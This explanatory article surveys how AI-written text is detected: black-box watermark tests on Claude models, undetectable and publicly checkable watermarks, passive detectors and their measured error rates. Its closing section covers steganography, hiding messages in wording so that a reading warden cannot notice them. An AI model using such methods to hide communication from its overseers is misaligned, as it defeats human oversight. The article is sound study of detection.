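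| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 points (marked) | Not retested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 points (unmarked) | 47 points (marked) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 points (unmarked) | 13 points (marked) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | 48 points (marked) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 39 points (marked) |

The September result for Fable 5.1 was weak evidence by itself. The model refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the refusals could have created the pattern. The result was therefore inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Qwen3-8B, an open model with no watermark, also showed a difference of 59 points with the same kind of prompt.

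The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence. Between the two tests, Anthropic added the model to its list of those with text watermarks. The digit then began to affect the choice strongly, though the prompts were identical and there were no refusals. Mostly the same digits raised or lowered the share as for Fable 5.1, with a correlation of 0.86, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 showed similar patterns. Shared keys across all four models would explain this similarity, which would be a strange coincidence if each model simply had its own digit preferences. Anthropic may have changed something else about Sonnet 5 at the same time, but a watermark is the most plausible explanation.

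Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, although Anthropic lists it as watermarked too, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. Someone who tested only that model would have found no sign of a watermark.

More queries may not make a weak watermark detectable. Desyatirikov weakened SynthID-Text on the open model by cutting the tournament from nine rounds to one. The published test then detected the watermark in only 7% of trials with 100 samples per prompt and 13% with 1,000. With two rounds, it detected the watermark in every trial with just ten samples per prompt. The test detects only shifts that stand out from the ordinary variation between prompts, and extra samples don't reduce that variation.

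No published test of this kind seems to cover ChatGPT or Gemini since August 2026. A red-green test might work on OpenAI's textGrain if the same key and context always select the same table of probabilities. But OpenAI limits how much of the model's randomness the key may determine, which would weaken the signal. ChatGPT might also treat text copied from the prompt differently.

### Undetectable watermarks

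Better black-box tests could catch more of the schemes now in use, but cryptography sets a limit on what any such test can do. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, showed how to construct a watermark that nobody can feasibly detect without the key. Their definition imagines a tester D, which may be any efficient algorithm. D sends prompts to either the original model or the marked one, chooses each prompt in light of the earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 or 0. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

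|Pr[D outputs 1 with the original model] − Pr[D outputs 1 with the marked model]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the key length, and "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. With a long enough key, D's output is therefore practically independent of whether the watermark is on. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that the restriction to efficient algorithms is unavoidable. A tester with unlimited computing power could collect a lot of text and try every key.

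The construction relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Most modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers can use one to build a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to every efficient test.

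Replacing random numbers with pseudorandom ones is not enough to hide a watermark. Aaronson's scheme does this too, but it computes its numbers from the last few tokens. A tester can make those tokens recur, and the scheme then uses the same numbers again. Christ and colleagues avoid such repeats by waiting until the text is too unpredictable for anyone to reproduce:

1. The software samples normally and adds up −log₂(p) for each token, where p is the probability that the model gave the token it chose. The total is the empirical entropy, the number of random bits needed to produce that text.
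2. When the total passes a threshold, the software uses the text so far as a seed. It feeds the seed and the key into the pseudorandom function and uses the outputs to choose the later tokens.
3. The detector has the key but can't calculate where the unmarked opening ended, because that would require the prompt. It tries the possible end points and checks whether the following tokens match the numbers that each would produce.

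For example, if the threshold is 128 bits, any particular opening that reaches it has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If a tester collects a million answers to the same prompt, the chance that any two share a seed is less than one in 10²⁶, so the tester almost never sees the same pseudorandom numbers twice. If a prompt leaves the model no choice of wording, the total never reaches the threshold and the software adds no watermark.

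The original scheme's main weakness is short texts. If each token supplies one bit of entropy on average, the first 128 tokens are unmarked, and the detector needs many more after that. The scheme also does not survive much editing, though Golowich and Moitra (2024) have since worked on undetectable watermarks that withstand changes to a constant fraction of the text. Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

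The definition limits what an outside test of a model can establish:

1. Suppose that an efficient black-box test reports "no watermark" for 95% of unmarked models.
2. If a provider adds an undetectable watermark to one of these models, the probability of that report can change only by a negligible amount. Otherwise the test would itself be an algorithm that distinguishes the two versions, which the definition rules out.
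3. The test therefore also reports "no watermark" for about 95% of models with an undetectable watermark.
4. Since the report is equally likely in both cases, it gives no evidence about which of the two is true. If the tester thought they were equally likely before the test, they remain equally likely afterwards, however many queries the test used.

No efficient outside test can therefore establish that a model is unmarked if its provider might be using such a scheme. The argument doesn't apply to people with inside access, such as a regulator who could inspect the software that draws the tokens or an employee who could report that the company has a key. The argument also doesn't weaken positive results, because the possibility of a hidden watermark doesn't make false alarms more common.

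### What a negative test of a model is worth

The schemes that large providers have adopted are easier to detect than the best schemes possible in theory. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any scheme that distorts a model's output is detectable in the cryptographic sense. It counts the red-green scheme, Aaronson's scheme and the best-known fixed-sampling scheme among these, and describes an alternative that is undetectable if another standard cryptographic problem is hard. SynthID-Text is also detectable in this sense when its key stays fixed, as the result on Gemma-7B shows.

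Gloaguen and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had tested the cryptographic scheme of Christ and colleagues in experiments, and that it might generate text too slowly for practical use. They tried a simpler version of the idea by applying Aaronson's watermark only after a sufficiently unpredictable run of tokens. As they raised the required entropy, their black-box test lost power faster than the keyed detector did. A provider can therefore make its watermark harder for outsiders to detect without adopting the full cryptographic scheme, but the watermark also becomes weaker.

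Providers have reasons to want an undetectable watermark, since people who know about a mark may try to forge or avoid it. But a company that marks text to comply with the EU's rules gains little by denying that the mark exists, so undetectable watermarks are probably uncommon among the large providers.

A negative result can raise the probability that a model is unmarked, but it can't prove it. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a model is unmarked, 40% that it has a watermark of the kind now in use, and 10% that it has an undetectable one. The test has a 5% false positive rate and detects 95% of the ordinary watermarks. After a negative result, the probability that the model is unmarked is 81%. A test that detected every ordinary watermark and had no false positives would raise it only to 83%, because the model could still have an undetectable watermark.

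In practice, the detection rate matters more. If the test detects only 30% of ordinary marks, a negative result raises the probability that the model is unmarked from 50% to 56%. Desyatirikov's failures on Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5 suggest that the detection rate could be closer to 30% for a commercial model whose settings are secret. For now, a provider's statement that it marks a model is usually better evidence than a negative black-box test.

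### Testing a single passage

The model tests work because the tester can make the same context recur thousands of times. But a 400-token essay contains only about 400 contexts, most of which occur once. If "grey" follows "and", a reader without the key can't tell whether the key favoured "grey" there or the model would have chosen it anyway. To detect the watermark, that reader needs examples of what it does to similar text.

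In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose TTP-Detect, a system that lets a trusted third party, such as an accredited auditor, test for a watermark without having the key or knowing the scheme. The provider gives the auditor access to the model with a switch that turns the watermark on or off.

The auditor takes 6,000 text openings and has the provider's model continue each one twice, once with the watermark on and once with it off. The auditor uses these pairs to train a small language model to distinguish marked from unmarked text, and must repeat this for every combination of scheme and model. To test a passage, the auditor gives the provider's model its first 50 tokens and collects 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations as reference texts, which should resemble the passage in subject and style.

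The trained model maps the passage and each reference text to a point in a space with many dimensions. TTP-Detect then finds the seven reference texts nearest to the passage and gives a higher score if more of them are marked. It also uses two measures of distance to check whether the passage lies closer to the marked group as a whole than to the unmarked group. A separate language model measures how predictable the wording is and how much that varies from token to token, and the system ranks the passage against both groups. A formula fitted to examples combines the scores into one number, which the auditor compares with a threshold.

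Wang and colleagues tested the system on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OPT-6.7B. For the red-green scheme, it detected 98–100% of watermarked texts, with false positive rates of 0–5%. For SynthID-Text, it detected 86–91%, but with false positive rates of 7–21.5%. A positive result for SynthID-Text would multiply the odds of a watermark by 4 to 12. OpenAI's keyed detector multiplies them by 80 on its short psychology passages.

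This difference between schemes fits the theory of undetectable watermarks. TTP-Detect relies on overall differences between marked and unmarked text, and SynthID-Text keeps those differences small. With a fully undetectable scheme, TTP-Detect would do no better than guessing, even with the switch, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish marked from unmarked text. For the schemes now in use, longer texts make detection easier. TTP-Detect performed well on red-green texts of 100 tokens but needed longer texts for schemes that distort the text less.

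Wang and colleagues report that the system also works well on edited texts, even when up to half the words are replaced with synonyms. They describe editing the marked texts. If they didn't edit the unmarked texts too, the system may have partly detected the edits, because random synonyms, like a watermark, make wording less predictable. A fairer test would edit both groups in the same way.

A bigger limitation for teachers and editors is that TTP-Detect compares marked output with unmarked output from the same model. A student's own essay belongs to neither group. It might be closer to the marked texts, for example because the student's wording is less predictable than the model's. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on a large collection of unmarked texts, but the false positive rates above come from unmarked model output. An auditor would need to measure the rate again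 on human essays and on text from other AI models before using the system to accuse anyone.

The auditor also depends on the provider's honesty. A provider that wanted to avoid responsibility for a harmful text could give the auditor a version of the model with a different watermark, so the reference texts would not match the text in question. TTP-Detect removes the need to share the key, but it requires more cooperation than a teacher or an independent researcher is likely to get.

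### Watermarks that anyone can check

A provider can avoid this dependence by choosing a scheme with two keys, a private one for adding the mark and a public one for checking it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, do this with a digital signature, the same tool that secures C2PA metadata, but they put the signature into the wording itself. The software works as follows:

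1. The model writes an opening passage in the normal way.
2. The software computes a hash of that passage, signs it with the private key and turns the signature into a string of bits that looks random.
3. It divides the text that follows into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, one block for each bit. A hash function assigns every possible block a 0 or a 1, and the model keeps generating candidates for a block until one has the required bit.

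On average this takes two attempts per block. Anyone can then hash the opening and the blocks, recover the signature and check it with the public key. The checker does not need the provider's permission or have to show the text to anyone, which matters for something like a medical record. The public key cannot create signatures, so a forger has to copy a long run of genuine marked text.

If a block's wording is too predictable to produce the right bit, the software accepts the wrong one. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to the signature so that the checker can repair a limited number of these errors.

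A signature-based watermark needs a long text. Ed25519, a widely used signature method, produces 512 bits. With eight tokens per block, one signature would take 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, not counting the opening and the spare bits. Most student essays are shorter than that. Shorter blocks would reduce the length, but each block would offer less choice, so matching a bit would distort the text more.

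Edits also damage this kind of watermark more than an ordinary one, where each change removes only a little evidence. Replacing a single token in the opening changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. In the rest of the text, if an editor replaced one token in 20 at random, about a third of the eight-token blocks would contain a change, and about half of those would encode the wrong bit. About 17% of the bits would then be wrong, and a code that could repair this many errors would make the signature at least three times as long. Inserting a word is worse, because it shifts the boundaries of every later block.

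Fairoze and colleagues promise only what they call weak robustness, which means the checker can find the mark if a long enough run of tokens survives unchanged. If the software repeats the process throughout a long document, an excerpt may need to be almost twice as long as one opening and its signature to be sure of containing a complete pair. The method would suit an official report that people copy in full much better than a student's essay revised several times.

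Wang and colleagues describe PVMark, a 2025 proposal in which the provider keeps its secret key and runs the detector itself, but publishes a zero-knowledge proof with the result. This cryptographic proof shows that the provider did the calculation correctly without revealing anything about the key. A court could then check a company's claim that a text does not carry its watermark, though the company would still have to run the test. Existing watermarking schemes would also need changes to work with such proofs.

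## Detecting AI text that carries no watermark

If a student generates an essay with an open-weight model that adds no watermark, a watermark key can't help detect it. A checker can still use a passive detector, which looks for differences between AI and human writing. Some passive detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on examples of both kinds of writing.

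### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a similar model should assign them high probability too. The simplest test is to run a text through a language model, record the probability p of each token, and average −ln(p), which is higher for less likely tokens. A low average suggests that AI wrote the text.

The detector doesn't have the prompt, however. If someone asked a chatbot for a story about a beekeeper in orbit, words such as "hive" and "airlock" get low probabilities without that prompt, and the story may look human. Bahri and Wieting (2025) note in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* that the true probability of a text is an average over all the prompts that might have produced it, while the usual calculation assumes an empty prompt.

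Binoculars, an open-source detector from 2024, partly corrects for this with two related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions:

1. The software calculates the average surprise of the text's tokens under the instruction-trained model.
2. At each position, it takes all the tokens that this model might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates how surprising they would be on average to the other model. This gives the surprise to expect from AI text in the same context.
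3. It divides the first average by the second and flags the text as AI if the ratio is below a threshold.

Suppose the beekeeper story has an average surprise of 2.4 and an expected surprise of 3.2, for a ratio of 0.75. If a person's story on the same subject has an average surprise of 3.3 and the same expected surprise, its ratio is 1.03. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two.

A few strange words can defeat detectors based on predictability. Ten tokens with a probability of one in a million add about 1.4 to the average surprise of a 100-token text. When Bahri and Wieting replaced tokens at random, these detectors failed completely. Human writing that relies on stock phrases can be mistaken for AI text because it is also predictable.

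### Training a classifier

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, describe a classifier for scientific papers in enough detail to follow:

1. They collected proofs and paragraphs of prose from papers submitted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT.
2. They removed one passage at a time and had one of 15 language models write a replacement in the style of the paper. Each human passage therefore has an AI counterpart on the same subject, so the classifier can't succeed by learning which subjects AI writes about.
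3. They cut the passages into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and trained an open language model, Qwen3.5, to output the probability that a window came from AI.
4. To judge a new passage, the detector cuts it up in the same way and averages the probabilities.
5. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of about 350,000 other human passages exceeded it.

This detector caught 92% of prose passages and 88% of proofs from five leading models. Binoculars caught about 0.1% of the same text. A second version of the detector, which reads an image of the page and so keeps the layout of formulas, caught 93% of the prose and 92% of the proofs.

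Pangram, a commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. Less is public about how its rival GPTZero works. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GPTZero as a test of how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier.

By late 2026, a general-purpose chatbot could detect AI text about as well as a specialised detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models a text and a prompt asking who wrote it. Across 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One team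 member works at Pangram Labs, but the main finding, that general models match the company's product, hardly favours the company.

The chatbots also explain their verdicts, though the reasons they give may not determine those verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern AI. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they repeated the prompt.

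### How different AI and human writing must be

A watermark detector has a key that determines what to look for. Without a key, a passive detector must assume that AI and human writing differ in ways that also hold for new models, subjects and writers. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* how the size of this difference limits how well any detector can perform.

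The result uses two quantities, AUROC and total variation distance (TV). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. TV measures how far apart the distributions of AI and human text are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

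The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. Because of the limit, the curve can't enter a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

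If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a 1% false positive rate could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models write more like people. To support this assumption, Sadasivan and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the larger ones were closer to human web text. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording. GPT-2 also learned only to imitate web text, whereas companies train current chatbots further to give answers people prefer, which can move their style away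 from ordinary human writing.

Newer results suggest that the total variation distance (TV) between ordinary AI text and human text is still large. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for texts like those in the test. The theorem doesn't rule out good detection of such texts, but it could limit detection when someone trains or prompts a model to write like a particular person.

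### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), showing that many samples can reveal a difference too small to detect in one. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and the sentences differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.2, and checking it for the feature gives an AUROC of 0.60. Counting the feature across 25 independent sentences raises the AUROC to about 0.93, and with 100 sentences it exceeds 0.99.

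In general, the number of samples required grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε))

Here δ is the total variation distance for one sample and ε is the desired AUROC. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed, while raising ε from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it.

This reply doesn't contradict the theorem, because a collection of 100 sentences has a larger TV than a single sentence. The reply assumes that all the samples come from the same source and, in its basic form, that they are independent. Sentences in one essay share a subject and a style, so each adds less new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples, which increases the number required. A platform can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher may have only one essay, half of which the student may have written.

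In their experiments, longer texts were also easier to classify. Giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, an equally informative second passage should have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the increase.

Both results concern the best possible detector, which compares how likely a text is under the true distributions of AI and human writing. Nobody has those distributions, so researchers have to test actual detectors on real text to see how close they come to the best possible one.

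### Error rates by length, model and style

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from product reviews to novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the results with the threshold for labeling a passage as AI set at 0.5 out of 1.

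| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |

Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 but only 3% of those by Gemini, so an average over models would hide its main weakness.

Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, with thresholds fitted to their data. On product reviews of this length, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human texts and missed at most 1.5% of AI texts, while GPTZero flagged 3.0% and missed up to 13%. These error rates are higher than on long texts, but short texts also give a watermark detector very little evidence. A good passive detector may therefore do better than a watermark detector on a short review, even if the review is watermarked.

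Epoch AI tested how much the prompt affects detection, using detector versions from June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, all from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated 297 passages from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. They generated another 297 from prompts that included five passages by one of the writers and asked for an imitation of that writer's style.

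| Detector | Human text flagged | AI missed, short prompt | AI missed, imitation | AI missed, imitation of scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

So the low error rates on short prompts don't apply when a student gives the model samples of earlier essays. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientific writing, missing 16 of 33. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

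Software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection affects some detectors more than others. Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one such tool, StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer passages.

Finding no false positives means little without the number of texts tested. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would also flag none about one time in twenty. For Desai and colleagues' 9,687 texts, the corresponding rate is 0.03%. Other large samples also support a very low rate for Pangram. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common.

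A detector's false positive rate depends on which verdicts count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted, but much higher ones when "mixed" also counted. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting low-confidence ones together raised the rate about tenfold. The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of essays in an application.

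Detectors agree less on published writing, where AI may have contributed only part of the text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody had established who wrote the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

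### New models and unfamiliar subjects

Developers can train a detector only on text from models that already exist. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured what happens when new models arrive. They used 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained classifiers on rewrites from different versions and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

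A classifier trained on the model version it had to detect typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. A classifier trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. A classifier trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and by each later OpenAI version.

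These two failures coincided with the largest vocabulary changes between consecutive versions. *LLMTrace* (2025) also suggests that a model's newness alone does not make detectors fail. Its detectors did at least as well on newer models as on older ones, probably because their training data contained more text like that of the newer models.

Adding a classifier for each new model also increases false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 classifiers and flagged any abstract that at least one classifier flagged, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 12%. Trying many watermark keys inflates the rate in the same way. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions kept the rate below 1% but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

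Commercial products can fail in the same way. Pangram 3.3.2 labelled only one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI, but it missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, so a low false positive rate does not show that a detector can recognise the latest models. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction, a much smaller loss. The task may explain the difference, because a rewritten abstract keeps the human's ideas and many of the technical terms, while a model that writes a story chooses both the ideas and the words. Passive detectors probably work on most new models, but users can't assume that a detector works on a particular model until someone has tested it on that model.

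Detection rates also vary by subject. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 69% of AI prose from scientific papers but only 32% of AI proofs. When they reset its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate on this kind of writing, the figures rose to 87% and 66%, so much of the failure came from a threshold chosen for other kinds of text. Their own classifier's results show that AI proofs differ from human ones, but a detector needs suitable examples to learn the differences. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, while an open detector caught 36%.

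### Older failures and non-native writers

Passive detectors earned a poor reputation in 2023. That January, OpenAI released a classifier trained on the output of 34 language models, then withdrew it within months because of its low accuracy. That failure is weak evidence about the best current products, but some old tools are still in use. Jabarian and Imas tested an open classifier trained on GPT-2 text, and at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled 95% of their human passages as AI.

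Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues reported in the journal *Patterns* that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. A test that measures how predictable a text is would tend to have this bias, because someone with a smaller vocabulary is more likely to choose common words and constructions. A trained classifier would not necessarily have it, but could if its examples of human writing came mostly from native speakers.

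The newer evaluations only partly answer this concern. Epoch AI reports errors by genre and model, as do Jabarian and Imas, but neither evaluation reports them by the writer's first language. A very low overall false positive rate does limit how large the bias can be within the texts tested. If a tenth of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts had non-native authors, the single false positive would put that group's rate at 0.2% at most. But edited abstracts from a leading journal differ from a language learner's homework. A school with many language learners should test the detector on essays that they wrote under supervision.

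### What each kind of error means

A watermark detector's false positives are mostly chance matches with the key, so a writer who is wrongly flagged once will usually not be flagged on the next essay. A passive detector gives a false positive when a person's writing resembles AI text, so it may flag the same writer's essays repeatedly. Three positive results for one student are therefore much weaker evidence of AI use than three independent results would be.

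A provider can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance, using the corrections described earlier. No theory predicts how often people write like AI, so developers have to measure a passive detector's false positive rate on sample text, and the result applies only to similar text.

Suitable human text is also becoming harder to find. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that text posted online since 2022 is entirely human, so most developers use older writing. If people adopt phrases they read in chatbot answers, a threshold based on older writing could produce more false alarms than expected. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, many times its rate on older text. AI may have written some of those articles, so the actual false positive rate is unknown.

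A watermark detector is correct when it finds no watermark in unmarked AI text, but a passive detector that labels the same text human is wrong. Both can miss AI text that has been heavily rewritten, although Bahri and Wieting found that paraphrasing hurt watermark detection more. After another model paraphrased watermarked text, their watermark detectors did little better than chance, while passive detectors were typically right 70–80% of the time.

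### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Combining a watermark detector with a passive one helps most when they fail on different texts. Bahri and Wieting tested this on 100-token answers from Gemma-7B, an open Google model, marked with Aaronson's scheme. On equal numbers of human and AI texts, the watermark detector was right 90.4% of the time, and a passive classifier trained on Gemma's output was right 86.0% of the time. A formula that weighed both scores was right 98.3% of the time. On the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 75% with the watermark alone to over 95% with both, because predictable wording weakened the watermark but hardly affected the classifier. After paraphrasing, most combinations did little better than the passive detector alone, since almost no watermark remained.

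These results are most relevant to a provider that wants to recognise its own model's output. Every AI text in the experiment came from a watermarked model, so the formula could learn to treat a low watermark score as evidence of human writing. If a teacher used the same formula on essays from many chatbots, a missing watermark in an AI essay would count as evidence that the student wrote it.

Bahri and Wieting tested a simpler rule that avoids this. It flags a text if the watermark score is high and otherwise uses the passive detector's result, so a negative watermark result never cancels a positive passive one. The combined false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates, so a user may need to make both thresholds stricter.

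To see how much a negative watermark result should count, suppose a passive detector flags 90% of AI texts and 1% of human ones. The watermark detector has the 80% detection rate and 1% false positive rate used earlier. The table gives the probability of AI authorship, assuming the two detectors' errors are independent.

| Results | Starting probability 50% | Starting probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
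| Passive positive, no watermark test | 98.9% | 48% |
| Passive positive, watermark negative, coverage 0 | 98.9% | 48% |
| Passive positive, watermark negative, coverage 0.3 | 98.6% | 41% |
| Passive positive, watermark negative, coverage 1 | 94.8% | 16% |

For an editor who starts from a 1% probability, the effect of a negative watermark result depends on the detector's coverage. The result would reduce the probability from 48% to 16% if the detector could read the mark of every likely model, but should leave it at 48% if the detector could read none of them. An editor who can't estimate coverage should therefore not let the negative watermark result cancel the passive one. Even so, the 48% probability from the passive result is far too low to justify rejecting a submission without other evidence.

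The same caution applies when the watermark detector's result is positive and the passive detector's is negative. A negative result from a passive detector that catches 90% of a model's texts divides the odds of AI authorship by about ten. If the detector catches only 4%, as Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier did for Muse-Glimmer before they retrained it, a negative result reduces the odds by about 3% and should hardly affect the verdict.

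## Messages hidden in human edits

Watermark detectors and passive detectors are built to find signs that AI wrote a text, not messages that a person has hidden in its wording. Steganography is the practice of concealing information in an innocent-looking text so that only someone who knows the convention can read it. For example, two friends might agree that "big" in the first line of an email means yes and "large" means no.

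A watermark comes from the AI provider and usually conveys only whose mark it is, whereas whoever writes or edits the text can hide any message short enough to fit. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) points out that a covert message fails once an observer notices it, while a copyright mark can be public knowledge and an attacker still has to make it unusable. Anthropic could therefore announce its watermark without defeating the purpose, but the two friends would have to keep their convention secret.

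### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published the standard example in the early 1980s. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one. A letter in cipher would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. Researchers call the warden passive if he only reads the letters and active if he also changes them.

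Simmons had a more serious case in mind, which was then classified. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report facts such as how many missiles were there, but not where they were. Each side had to work out whether the other could use its sensors to hide forbidden data in the permitted reports.

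Since the 1990s, researchers have built systems that hide information in the choice between synonyms. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, explain that these systems can hide little because they can use only words with a real alternative in their context. For example, "large" can replace "big" in "a big house" but not in "my big sister". Many also need a thesaurus or similar resource, which some languages lack. Older systems usually hid about one bit per sentence, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

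Most newer methods have a language model generate the whole text so that it encodes the message. This gives the sender a choice at nearly every token, so the text can hide much more information. A person editing a finished text can hide information only where another wording would fit.

### What the watermark detector reports

The 400-token red-green passage from the earlier sections has 260 green tokens and a z-score of 6.0. Suppose an editor replaces 40 isolated words, each a single token, and has two acceptable replacements for each. The edited passage then has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, about a trillion, so the choices can carry at most 40 bits. That is enough for a 12-digit telephone number or an eight-letter word.

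If the scheme uses one preceding token to set each token's colour, each change resets the colour of the new token and the one after it, so 80 tokens are reset in total. About 52 of them were green before the edit, and about 40 will be green afterwards. The expected green count falls from 260 to 248, and z falls from 6.0 to 4.8, which is above the threshold of 4. The probability that the count falls below 240, where z equals 4, is about 7%, so the detector will usually still report a watermark.

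The drop may be somewhat larger in practice, because the model usually had a choice at words with good synonyms, and such words carry more of the watermark. If 80% of the replaced tokens had been green instead of 65%, the expected count would be 242 and z would be 4.2. The number of preceding tokens matters more. With four, each isolated change resets five scores, which lowers the expected count to 230 and z to 3.0. The detector would then usually report no watermark, but innocent edits can have the same effect, as OpenAI's tests with synonyms showed.

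Neither result contains information about the message. The detector tests for one pattern under one key and reduces the passage to a single count between 0 and 400, so billions of versions with different messages must share the same count. Reading the message requires knowing the editor's convention, which is unrelated to the provider's key.

If the original passage had no watermark, z would be near zero both before and after the edits, because the edits would only replace some random colours with others.

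### Measuring how well a message is hidden

A searcher has to ask whether the wording is what one would expect from someone with nothing to hide. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test between two explanations, that the text is ordinary (C) or that it carries a message (S). The measure of hiddenness is the relative entropy between the two distributions:

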